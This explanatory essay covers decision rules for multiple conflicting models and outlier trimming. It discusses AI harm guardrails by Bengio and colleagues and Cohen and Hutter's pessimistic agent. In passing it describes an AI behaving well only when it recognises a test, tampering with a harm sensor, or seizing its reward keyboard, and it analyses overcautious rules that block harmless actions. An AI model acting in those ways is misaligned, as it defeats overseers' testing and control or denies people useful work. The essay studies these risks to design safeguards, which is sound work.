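# Whether dropping outlier models throws away the risk of catastrophe

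## The single-model veto and the argument against trimming

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it can't be sure what its choices will lead to. The agent can use several models at once, where a model is any description of the world that gives probabilities for what follows an action, such as a physical theory or one expert's estimate. Models often disagree, and sometimes only one predicts a disaster. Engineers who choose the height of a sea wall face this problem, as do climate scientists who pool simulations and computer scientists who design cautious AI agents.

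Some cautious rules forbid an agent to act while even one plausible model predicts that acting will turn out worse than doing nothing. An agent that follows such a rule may end up doing very little. One remedy is trimming, which means dropping a model because its prediction lies far from those of the others. Critics reply that outlying models are the ones that capture rare catastrophes, so an agent that trims throws away the warnings it most needs. Whether they are right depends largely on how closely the outlying models match the models that predict catastrophe.

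### A rule that needs every model to agree

The economist Truman Bewley worked out the best-known rule of this kind. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a text he first circulated in 1986, began from Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. The distinction does no work in standard Bayesian theory. A Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution and picks the action with the highest expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. That theory assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can rank any two options. Bewley gave up this assumption. An agent that satisfies the remaining axioms behaves as if it held a whole set of distributions, $\Pi$, and it prefers option $x$ to option $y$ only when

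$$E_\pi[x] > E_\pi[y] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

If even one distribution in the set $\Pi$ ranks the options in the opposite order, the agent has no preference between them. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) treats each distribution as a different theory about the state of the world. On that reading, $\Pi$ is the agent's plausible set, the models it takes seriously when it decides.

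An agent with no preference still has to do something, so Bewley added what he called inertia. The agent has a status quo, which is its default when it does not act, and leaves it only for something it prefers. The status quo might be an old plan, waiting, or asking a human. Together, the two ideas give the unanimity rule, under which the agent leaves the status quo only if the action is at least as good under every model in the plausible set. (Bewley required strictly better, but the difference does not matter below.) *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains the name by picturing the models as a panel of experts who should all agree. A doctor who follows the rule moves a patient from an established treatment to a new one only if the new one has the better expected result under every theory she takes seriously.

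Bewley thought the rule explained behaviour that is puzzling under Bayesian theory. An investor who finds an opportunity hard to evaluate will usually stay out, because the investment would need a positive expected value under every distribution in a large set. Two people who disagree about an event will mostly refuse to bet on it, because both will want a bet only when one person's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest.

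The rule also gives each model in the plausible set a veto. It blocks an action that does worse than the status quo under even one model, even if the action does better under all the others. How likely that one model is doesn't matter, because $\Pi$ is a set without weights. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) describes agreement across every scenario as a demanding standard that leaves many pairs of options unranked. The paper frames the choice of rule as a trade-off between decisiveness and conviction, and Bewley's rule strongly favours conviction.

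The unanimity rule differs from maxmin, another cautious rule, which scores each option by its lowest expected value across the set of models and picks the option with the highest score. Maxmin ranks every option and needs no status quo. The two rules agree whenever the status quo has the same expected value under every model. They can give different answers when the expected value of doing nothing varies across models, because maxmin may then compare the worst case for acting under one model with the worst case for doing nothing under another, while unanimity compares the two within each model.

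### Trimming and screening

An agent can act more often by shrinking its plausible set, but its reasons for dropping a model matter a great deal. Suppose ten engineers estimate the load a bridge can carry. Nine say about 40 tonnes and one says 12. Trimming drops the 12 because it is far from 40. Screening drops a model because the evidence counts against it or because it has too little support, whatever it predicts. Someone who screens would check whether the tenth engineer assumed the right grade of steel, and would also drop an estimate of 40 that assumed the wrong one.

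A Bayesian agent can screen models by posterior weight, the probability it gives each model after seeing the data. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learner that keeps only the models with the highest weights, up to a fixed share of the total weight.

Evidence is less useful against a contrived model, one built to fit past data and predict disaster, with no independent reason to believe it. For example, the hypothesis that the bridge holds every lorry except green ones, on a road that no green lorry has yet used, fits the record as well as the sensible hypothesis does. No observation to date counts against it, so an agent that wants to reject it must argue that it deserved little credence to begin with. People disagree about such judgements. Trimming is appealing partly because it removes the green-lorry model without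 anyone having to make that argument, but it would remove a correct warning from the tenth engineer in the same way.

### The argument against trimming

Laid out in steps, the critics' case looks something like this.

1. A small probability of a very large loss can be reason enough not to act.
2. When an action carries such a tail risk, few models in the plausible set predict the loss. Most predict that things will go well.
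3. Trimming drops a model because its prediction lies far from those of the others.
4. So trimming tends to drop the models that predict the loss.
5. An agent that has dropped them will sometimes act and meet the disaster, and that loss is far larger than the gains it would have given up by holding back.
6. So the agent should not trim.

The claim about small probabilities has wide support. Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the idea that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* defends precaution from self-interest alone, with arguments that parallel those of Pascal and William James. It does not assume that anyone finds the models that predict catastrophe convincing.

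*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the claim about where the risk sits with a committee of wise people. Their theories all fit the data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging their predictions of harm works if the majority agrees with that member. If the correct member is in the minority, the average can be low while the true risk is high. Taking the highest prediction guarantees that the committee doesn't underestimate the danger. It also lets any mistaken member block any action, and Bengio and colleagues go on to correct for how plausible each theory is.

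The word "exactly" makes the sentence "rare catastrophes are exactly what minority models capture" ambiguous. It can mean that catastrophic risks appear in the predictions of minority models, the ones whose predictions few or no others share (the location claim), or that minority models that predict disaster are mostly right (the accuracy claim). These claims are converses, and the first can be true while the second is badly false. In an invented example, two out of 10,000 decisions conceal a disaster, and in both cases only one model predicts it. In 500 of the other decisions, a lone model predicts a disaster that would not have come. A minority model predicted every real disaster, but only 2 of the 502 lone warnings, about 0.4 percent, were correct.

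There is some evidence that people who make successful extreme predictions are poor forecasters in general. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event probably relies on intuition and neglects much of the available information, so the success is likely to indicate poor accuracy over a wide range of forecasts. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, their field data were three years of quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. The forecasters who had the biggest successes by going against the consensus were the least accurate over the long run. This counts against the accuracy claim, but the evidence is limited because it doesn't concern catastrophes, and average accuracy is the wrong measure for someone whose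 one correct prediction might save a city.

The location claim has a good argument behind it when the mainstream estimate of a risk is extremely low. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is conditional on the report's argument being sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues argue that this extra uncertainty is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because practically any other value is higher than a starting figure that low.

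The same paper shows that this reasoning matters little when the mainstream estimate is already high. If that estimate is 10 percent, allowing for a flawed argument might raise it to 10.001 percent, so nearly all the risk was already in the main model, as it is in Russian roulette. If every model in the set gives the same 1 percent chance of disaster, there is no outlier, and trimming discards none of the risk.

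The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, Price's example of an ignored warning, is a mixed case for the critics. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, argued for hours the day before the launch that the cold made it too dangerous. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the NASA engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. So the higher estimate seems to have been fairly ordinary among people who knew the hardware, and an outlier only among those who could approve the launch. Price also notes that the Thiokol engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Any reasonable screening would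 have kept their warning, so the case is weak evidence for keeping warnings that such screening would remove.

### Ten models

The rules can give very different results. For example, an agent might have ten equally weighted models, nine of which predict that an action will gain 1, while the tenth predicts that it will lose 1,000. All ten predict that doing nothing will yield 0.

The unanimity rule refuses the action, because the tenth model rates it below the status quo. Trimming removes the tenth model, and since the remaining nine all predict a gain, the agent acts. Averaging keeps all ten and gives

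$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 1000}{10} = -99.1,$$

so an agent that maximises expected value refuses as well. It refuses for a different reason, though, and this becomes clear once the weights change. Let $p$ be the agent's credence in the tenth model, that is, the probability it gives that model of being correct. The expected value of acting is

$$(1-p) \times 1 - 1000p = 1 - 1001p,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below 1/1,001, or roughly a tenth of a percent.

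| Credence in the lone model | Expected value of acting | Unanimity | Trimming | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −499.5 | refuse | act | refuse |
| 1/10 | −99.1 | refuse | act | refuse |
| 1/1,001 | 0 | refuse | act | either |
| 1/100,000 | about 0.99 | refuse | act | act |

The columns for unanimity and trimming never change because neither rule depends on how likely the lone model is. As a result, trimming gives the wrong answer at the top of the table and unanimity gives the wrong answer at the bottom. An agent that starts with equal weights should act only if it gets evidence that favours the other nine models by more than about 111 to 1. That evidence, rather than the distance between the predictions, would give it good reason to set the tenth model aside.

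More generally, for a possible gain $G$ and a possible loss $L$, the agent should act only if its credence in the model of disaster is below $G/(G+L)$, which expresses Price's slogan as a formula. Because this threshold depends on the stakes, no single screening cut-off suits every decision. An agent that drops all models below 1 percent would drop a tenth model with a credence of 1/200, even though acting would still lose about 4 on average. Some approaches therefore let the plausible set grow with the stakes.

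Given the threshold, the critics don't need the accuracy claim. With stakes of a thousand to one, a lone warning deserves attention even if a thousand like it are false for each that is true, so the 0.4 percent hit rate in the invented record above would be enough. But this argument relies on a hit rate, or at least on some credence that the warning deserves. It therefore supports keeping the lone model in the calculation at its proper weight, but not giving it a veto regardless of weight.

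### The symmetry objection

If anyone can write a model of disaster, it is unclear how much credence a lone one deserves. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson took up a version of this problem in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), a paper about nanotechnology. He examined what he called mere possibility arguments, which are arguments for avoiding an action because it can lead to a terrible outcome. People can construct any number of these. For example, almost any action, or failure to act, might stir up a social conflict that ends in war.

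We can add an eleventh model to the example, under which the action still gains 1 but doing nothing loses 1,000. If the agent gives the tenth and eleventh models the same credence $p$, the expected advantage of acting over doing nothing is $1 - p$. The two disasters nearly cancel, and the ordinary gain decides in favour of acting. Under maxmin the two options tie, because each has a worst case of −1,000. The unanimity rule still rules out the action because of the tenth model. It would do so even if the eleventh model were a thousand times more credible than the tenth, because the rule lets a model veto acting but not doing nothing.

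*Precautions & nature* makes a related objection to the precautionary principle in regulation, the idea that one should avoid steps that create a risk of harm. The essay argues that the principle, applied at full strength, is paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each of these carries its own risks. Defaulting to the status quo removes the paralysis, but it disregards every model in which the status quo is the dangerous option. Under the unanimity rule, two doctors with identical beliefs could treat otherwise identical patients differently, one continuing a drug and the other not starting it, because only the first patient was already taking it. Bewley acknowledged that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality" but an extra assumption that rationality permits.

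The assumption is sometimes sensible. Cohen and Hutter's agent falls back on a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that its designers already know to be safe. If the default has a safe record, that record is evidence against any model in which the default ends in catastrophe. The agent then has a reason to treat the two sides differently, which it would not have if the default were merely familiar.

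Hansson accepted that a bare possibility is sometimes reason enough not to act. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it can be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop him, though nobody has any grounds for thinking that it is. Hansson proposed two tests for separating such cases from idle ones. The first is whether the action might just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. The second is whether the disaster is just as plausible without the action. The warning about the pistol passes both tests, since pulling the trigger does no comparable good and leaving it alone shoots nobody. The story about social conflict and war fails because it applies equally to every option. These tests are much closer to screening than to trimming, because they depend on the reasons for believing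 a prediction, and a very extreme prediction can pass.

Defenders of precaution mostly accept some filter of this sort. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle agree a threat must be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy, before it warrants precaution. Price considers the worry known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts a concession by threatening an enormous harm that is almost certainly imaginary. He calls it a reasonable point and answers that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. For AI, his own subject, he thinks the objection hardly applies, since the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. His answer is sound, but it gives up the veto, because whether a warning counts now depends on who issues it and what they know.

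It is easier to agree that some catastrophic risks are acceptable than to say which ones. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that without a proviso about acceptable risks, any increase in catastrophic risk, however small, could outweigh any benefit under the principle. The paper then offers a proof that two kinds of proviso each violate a condition that, in its author's view, any good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy.

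Where the line should fall depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the ten-model example, a false alarm, meaning a prediction of a disaster that wouldn't have happened, makes the agent forgo a gain of 1, while a missed disaster makes it lose 1,000. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions respond to this kind of imbalance. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms about heart attacks to miss as few as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

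The losses from false alarms also add up. A contrived model that no evidence can rule out blocks the action every time it comes up, and after a thousand refusals the agent has lost as much as it would have in one disaster. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The forgone gain can also be large. If the new treatment would save as many lives as the disaster would take, a false alarm does as much harm as a missed disaster, and the credence at which the doctor should hold back rises from 1/1,001 to 1/2.

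## A harm guardrail that consults the most pessimistic plausible theory

For their committee of wise people, Bengio and colleagues look for a rule between averaging the predictions of harm and following the most alarming one. They take the highest prediction, but only among the members whose theories still have enough support. ("Theory" is their word for a model.)

The rule is meant for a guardrail, a check that runs whenever an AI agent proposes an action and blocks the action if harm is too likely. Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that ordinary safety testing isn't enough, because a system that passes spot checks may still be dangerous. The conditions of real use may differ from those of the test, or the system may recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. A guardrail judges each action in its own context. Ideally it would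 use the probability of harm under the true model, but nobody knows which model is true, so Bengio looks for an upper bound on that probability that an agent could work out from its data.

### Which models stay in the set

Each model starts with a prior, its weight before any data come in. After each observation the agent lists the models by posterior weight, from heaviest to lightest. Writing $w_n$ for the posterior weight of the $n$-th model on the list, the agent keeps that model if

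$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The heaviest model always passes, so the set is never empty. Further down the list the weights shrink and the running total grows, so once one model fails, all those below it fail too. Any model with a weight of at least $\alpha$ is sure to stay, because the running total can't exceed 1. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models.

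The guardrail rejects an action if any model in this plausible set puts the probability of harm above a cutoff $C$.

For example, an AI agent that runs a chemical plant might propose heating a tank. The agent has three models of the tank's safety valve, and the cutoff is 0.01.

| Model | Posterior weight | Weight divided by running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve sound | 0.90 | 1 | 0.001 |
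| Valve worn | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.002 |
| Valve cracked | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The weighted average of the three harm probabilities is

$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.09 \times 0.002 + 0.01 \times 0.6 \approx 0.007,$$

so a guardrail that averages accepts the action. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the cracked-valve model drops out, the highest remaining probability is 0.002, and the guardrail again accepts. With $\alpha = 0.009$ the cracked-valve model stays, and the guardrail rejects.

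About 85 percent of the average risk came from the cracked-valve model, so the agent with $\alpha = 0.05$ discarded most of the risk when it screened out that model. Critics fear this result from trimming, but here screening produces it. If the cracked-valve model's weight were 0.90, trimming would still drop it, while screening would keep it at any $\alpha$. New evidence can also bring a screened model back. A pressure reading twenty times as likely under a cracked valve as under the other two models would raise the cracked-valve model's weight from 0.01 to about 0.17.

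It is less clear whether $\alpha = 0.009$ gives a better answer than the average. The average already gives the cracked valve its proper weight and is still below the cutoff. Once a model is in the plausible set, its weight no longer matters, so the cracked-valve model can block the action by itself, much as it would under the unanimity rule. As a result, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.011 to 0.009 raises the guardrail's estimate of harm from 0.002 to 0.6 with no change in the evidence.

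### Why the true model tends to stay

The reason to accept this jumpiness is a guarantee that holds if the true model is among those the agent started with. Let $p$ be the true model's prior. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true model's posterior weight never falls below $\delta p$. This bound holds at all steps simultaneously, so the agent can check its guardrail after each observation without weakening the guarantee.

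So if the designer sets $\alpha$ below $\delta p$, the true model stays in the plausible set throughout with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one. If the true model has a prior of 0.1 and the designer wants 95 percent confidence, any $\alpha$ below 0.005 is enough. If the valve is cracked and the model that says so has a prior of 0.1, then $\alpha = 0.009$ gives a guarantee of just under 91 percent, and $\alpha = 0.05$ gives one of just under 50 percent.

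The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's weight (1/weight). Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent has two models with a prior of 1/2 each. The true model gives heads a probability of 0.5, and its rival gives heads 0.9. The inverse starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the true model's weight falls to about 0.36 and the inverse rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the weight rises to about 0.83 and the inverse falls to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the expected inverse after the toss is the average of 2.8 and 1.2, which equals the starting value of 2.

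This holds for any rival. Each observation multiplies the rival's weight, relative to the true model's, by the probability the rival gave that observation divided by the probability the true model gave it. Here the factor is 1.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, which averages 1. A rival's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can gain on some observations only by losing on others, and when the true model generates the data, the rival's average factor is never above 1. A quantity like the inverse weight, whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, is called a supermartingale.

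Ville's inequality completes the proof. If a supermartingale can't go negative, its chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse weight to the price of a stock that no one can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could profit on average by buying it and selling once it had risen that much. The weight falls to $\delta$ times the prior when the inverse weight grows by a factor of $1/\delta$, so the chance of this ever happening is at most $\delta$.

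The argument holds even when observations depend on one another, as they can for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. For independent observations, the paper gives a simpler rule that uses only the model with the highest product of weight and harm probability. In the valve example, that is the cracked-valve model, with a product of 0.006, so this rule also rejects the action. Given enough independent data, the model it picks is at least as pessimistic as the true one, though the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

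The guarantee also limits the risk of each action but not the total risk over a run. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 1 percent chance of harm, has about a 22 percent chance of causing harm at least once.

### A correct model with a low prior

The designer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $p$, the true model's prior. If $p$ is one in ten thousand, 95 percent confidence requires an $\alpha$ below five in a million. An $\alpha$ of 0.009 would give no guarantee, since $\delta$ would have to be larger than 1. Bengio describes the results as assuming "a sufficiently broad prior", and the guarantee depends heavily on that assumption.

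Evidence can raise the weight of a correct model that starts with a low prior, but only if that model predicts the observations better than its rivals do. A model of a rare catastrophe often makes the same predictions as its rivals under ordinary conditions. If the crack in the valve matters only above a temperature the tank has never reached, no reading so far has changed the cracked-valve model's weight relative to the others, so that relative weight still depends only on the priors.

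An unlucky observation can also permanently lower the true model's weight. To show that their lower bound is close to the best possible, Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true model gives a particular first observation a probability of only $\delta$, a rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two make identical predictions from then on. The observation occurs with probability $\delta$. If it does, the true model's weight falls to roughly $\delta$ times its prior, provided that prior was small, and later observations can't restore it because both models predict them equally well.

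So screening by weight can also drop a correct model if its prior was too low. This could happen to a correct warning that the agent's designers never took seriously.

The obvious remedy is to lower $\alpha$, but this also admits contrived models. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. They have no bound on how much such models could hamper the agent, and they suggest using a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's design does.

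A low $\alpha$ does have one attractive use, which is guarding against sensor tampering. Suppose one model describes when harm occurs, and another describes when a sensor records harm. While the sensor works, the two fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both will very probably remain in the set during that time. If the first model counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt to tamper, before the sensor fails and the data can distinguish the two models.

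### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a 10-armed bandit, a problem modelled on a row of slot machines. The agent can see ten yes-or-no features of each arm. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded, and an arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent begins with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and updates those weights after every pull.

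If a single reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death in the paper. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The paper compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several values of the cutoff $C$. The first uses the highest harm probability in the $\alpha$ set. The second uses the simpler rule for independent data, although the data here are not independent. The third uses the posterior average, and the fourth is a "cheating" guardrail that is given the true list.

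With the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died at low cutoffs but often died at a cutoff of 0.1. That isn't surprising, since 25 pulls with a 10 percent risk each would kill it about 93 percent of the time. With the average, the agent never died at low cutoffs but often died at higher ones, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

The $\alpha$ guardrail's results depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near 1, the guardrail seldom rejected anything, and the agent died often. The extra risk raised reward up to a point, but at a cutoff of 0.1, early deaths began to lose more reward than the risk gained. When $\alpha$ was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even at the higher cutoffs. The rule for independent data was about as conservative. For middling values of $\alpha$, the guardrail did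 about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

That is a weak result for a rule meant to improve on averaging, but the test favored averaging. The experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so over many episodes the average gave the correct frequency of harm. Consulting the most pessimistic model is meant to protect against a bad prior, and no agent in this experiment had one. The test therefore can't show what happens when the correct model starts with a very low weight.

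The experiment also can't show much about rare catastrophes. An arm whose average reward is at the threshold explodes on about half its pulls, so harm was common and the agent had many chances to learn about it. All 1,024 models had the same form, and none was contrived to fit the past perfectly and then predict disaster. With so few models, the agent could also calculate its weights exactly, which no one can do for a realistic model of the world.

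In another test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or explosions, while the experimenters compared the guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities of harm. With equal priors of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, but at larger values the guardrail still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires. However, when an arm's true harm probability was 0.5, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated it. The good overall record came from safer arms, so a designer who checked only how often the estimates were high enough would have missed the failures on the more dangerous arms.

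### One combined prediction instead of a maximum

A later design from an overlapping group drops the search for the most pessimistic model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a Predictor, a neural network that developers would train to estimate how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. The paper is theoretical and doesn't report a test of a working version.

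Before the system releases an output, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm twice, once assuming the system releases the output and once assuming the system withholds it. The guardrail compares the log-odds of the two estimates, where the log-odds of a probability $q$ are $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. If releasing the output raises the log-odds by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it. The paper calls this threshold $\alpha$, but it does not determine which models the system considers.

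Each of the two estimates is a single prediction that approximates the posterior average over all models. The Predictor sometimes samples several possible explanations before it answers, then averages over them. The guardrail never takes a maximum over models, so it is most similar to the bandit guardrail that uses the average.

A minority model can still determine whether a guardrail blocks an action. Suppose that leaving the chemical tank alone carries a 0.001 chance of harm under all three valve models. Heating it raises the average chance to about 0.007, an increase of 1.96 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the action. Without the cracked-valve model, the increase would be only about 0.09, so the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues also rely on this effect for ambiguous statements. A hazardous reading that the evidence supports adds to the estimate of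 harm even when a benign reading is more likely. For extra caution, they rely on a low threshold and on withholding outputs when the Predictor is very uncertain.

If the cracked-valve model had a weight of one in a million, the rise would be about 0.09, the same as without the model. Contrived models with low enough weights therefore can't block an action on their own, and nobody has to drop them. The paper's prior helps keep those weights low because it strongly favours models with short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a special exception that takes 20 bits to write down reduces a model's prior by a factor of about a million. This would reduce the weight of the green-lorry model of the bridge, but also that of a correct warning that happened to be complicated. It would not reduce the weight of a contrived model with a short description.

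Comparing release with withholding also partly answers the symmetry objection, because the calculation now includes the risks of doing nothing. But making the comparison in log-odds can allow a large increase in risk while blocking a much smaller one. A threshold of 1 allows an output that raises the chance of harm from 20 to 40 percent, which adds 0.98 to the log-odds, but stops the agent from heating the tank, which raises the chance of harm by only 0.6 of a percentage point. The paper limits its analysis to settings where withholding is the conservative choice and acknowledges that the threshold needs separate treatment in other settings.

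Here too, many outputs that each pass the check could together cause serious harm, so the paper has to assume that the total risk from a whole run of outputs, as judged by the ideal posterior, stays acceptable. Its main theorem addresses another danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to let a harmful plan pass the check. The theorem bounds the probability of this by the product of two quantities that no one can compute directly in practice.

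All of these safety claims are relative to the posterior, which may give the true model little weight. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. If the valve is cracked but the cracked-valve model has a weight of one in a million, the guardrail will let the agent heat the tank, just as it would if that model were contrived.

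## A pessimistic agent protected by a false model of disaster

Contrived models are mostly a nuisance in Bengio and colleagues' designs, but Cohen and Hutter designed an agent whose safety depends on them. They wanted a reinforcement learner (an agent that learns from rewards how to act) to avoid even failures its designers hadn't thought of and so couldn't forbid. Their proof that the agent would probably do this relies on a false model of the world.

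### The worst case among the heaviest models

The agent starts with a large set of models. Each one predicts what the agent will observe and what reward, between 0 and 1, it will receive after any sequence of actions. The proof assumes that one of these models is true. Nearly all earlier work on unforeseen failures assumed that the world moves among a finite number of states by fixed rules, but this proof doesn't.

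At each step the agent ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$ of the total. It then applies the maxmin rule to this set, following the policy (a complete plan of what to do in each situation) with the best worst case across these models. The paper describes an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ as 95 percent pessimistic.

Suppose the agent controls a heater in a chemical plant. The heater's dial goes up to 10, and nobody has ever turned it past 6. Every model in the set predicts a steady reward of 0.6 at setting 6. Most predict 0.9 at setting 9, but one predicts that the reward will drop to 0 and stay there. The worst case at setting 9 is therefore 0, so the agent leaves the dial at 6.

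If every policy has a worst case of 0, the agent defers to its mentor, who chooses the next action instead.

### How the proof works

Let $\mu$ be the true model, and let $E$ be any event that hasn't happened yet, such as someone turning the dial to 9. Cohen and Hutter construct a second model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. This disaster model has the same form as the green-lorry model of the bridge.

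1. The disaster model is one of the models the agent starts with. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by giving the agent every model that a computer can run within some limit on time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can detect within a related limit. Adding a check for $E$ to the program for $\mu$ gives a program for $\mu_E$.
2. Until $E$ happens, the two models give every observation the same probability. No data can count against $\mu_E$ without counting equally against the truth. If the prior of $\mu_E$ is $c$ times that of $\mu$, its posterior weight also stays at $c$ times that of $\mu$.
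3. The true model's weight probably never falls far below its prior, by the same inequality that supports Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. The weight of $\mu_E$ then can't fall far either.
4. The models outside the set weigh less than $1-\beta$ in total, so $\mu_E$ must be inside it whenever its own weight is above $1-\beta$.
5. While $\mu_E$ is in the set, any policy that causes $E$ with its next action has a worst case of 0. The agent will prefer any policy with a better worst case, and if there isn't one, it defers. In both cases the agent doesn't cause $E$ itself.

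The protection can fail only if the weight of $\mu$ falls to $(1-\beta)/c$. Writing $w$ for the prior of $\mu$, this gives

$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. It covers the agent's whole lifetime, and it holds even if nobody knows how to describe $E$ or would recognise it at the time.

The theorem can require $\beta$ to be extremely close to 1. If $c = 0.001$ and $w = 0.1$, the disaster model starts with a weight of 0.0001. To keep the chance of failure below 1 percent, the set must still include that model after its weight has fallen a hundredfold, so $1-\beta$ can be at most one in a million. With $\beta = 0.99$, the formula bounds the chance of failure at 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

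Letting the mentor choose the first actions helps somewhat. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could treat its beliefs after a long mentor-led period as its new prior, which could make $w$ quite large. But the data from that period leave $c$ unchanged as long as $E$ hasn't happened. Even with $w$ close to 1, $1-\beta$ would have to be about one in 100,000 or less.

### What the disaster model knows

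The proof holds whether or not setting 9 is dangerous. The disaster model contains no information about the strength of the tank or the chemistry inside it, and there is another model just like it for setting 8. The disaster model is false even if setting 9 would burst the tank, because it predicts a reward of 0 and Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum.

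The true model may even predict high rewards for the catastrophe. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards at a keyboard, and the agent could seize the keyboard and enter the maximum reward forever. The true model predicts high rewards for doing so, which would give an agent that used only that model a reason to seize the keyboard. Including the false model, which predicts disaster, would stop the agent.

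This design at least partly supports the critics of trimming. The disaster model's prediction is far from the others, so an agent that trimmed would drop it and lose the protection. Screening could also drop it, because with $\beta = 0.99$ the heavier models could easily fill the set without it.

Critics usually defend minority models on the grounds that they capture rare catastrophes, but models like this one predict disaster for every new event, harmless or not. If one new event in 10,000 is a catastrophe, 9,999 of the 10,000 disaster models are false. They protect the agent by making it avoid new events in general. Whether that is a good policy depends on how much the agent loses by avoiding the harmless ones.

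### The cost of blocking everything new

The same value of $\beta$ that blocks one event also blocks every other event whose disaster model has at least as high a relative prior. This helps safety in one respect, because the chances of failure don't add up across events. All the disaster models with $c$ of at least 0.001 stay in the set unless the true model's weight falls too far, so the 1 percent bound covers all of them at once.

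This also means designers can't use $\beta$ to allow a harmless event while blocking an equally simple catastrophe. If an agent won't be the first to burst the tank, it also won't be the first to try a setting that would double the plant's output. The prior of a disaster model usually depends on how long a program must be to detect the event, which is unrelated to how harmful the event is.

Protection is weaker against complicated catastrophes. If each extra bit of program halves the prior, an event that takes 30 bits to detect has a $c$ of about one in a billion, and $1-\beta$ has to shrink to about one in a trillion. The theorem can also cover delayed harm, because "the agent takes an action that will probably cause an explosion next year" counts as an event that happens as soon as the agent acts. But a program would have to detect that event within the limits on time and memory, and predicting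 an explosion a year ahead could take a lot of computing.

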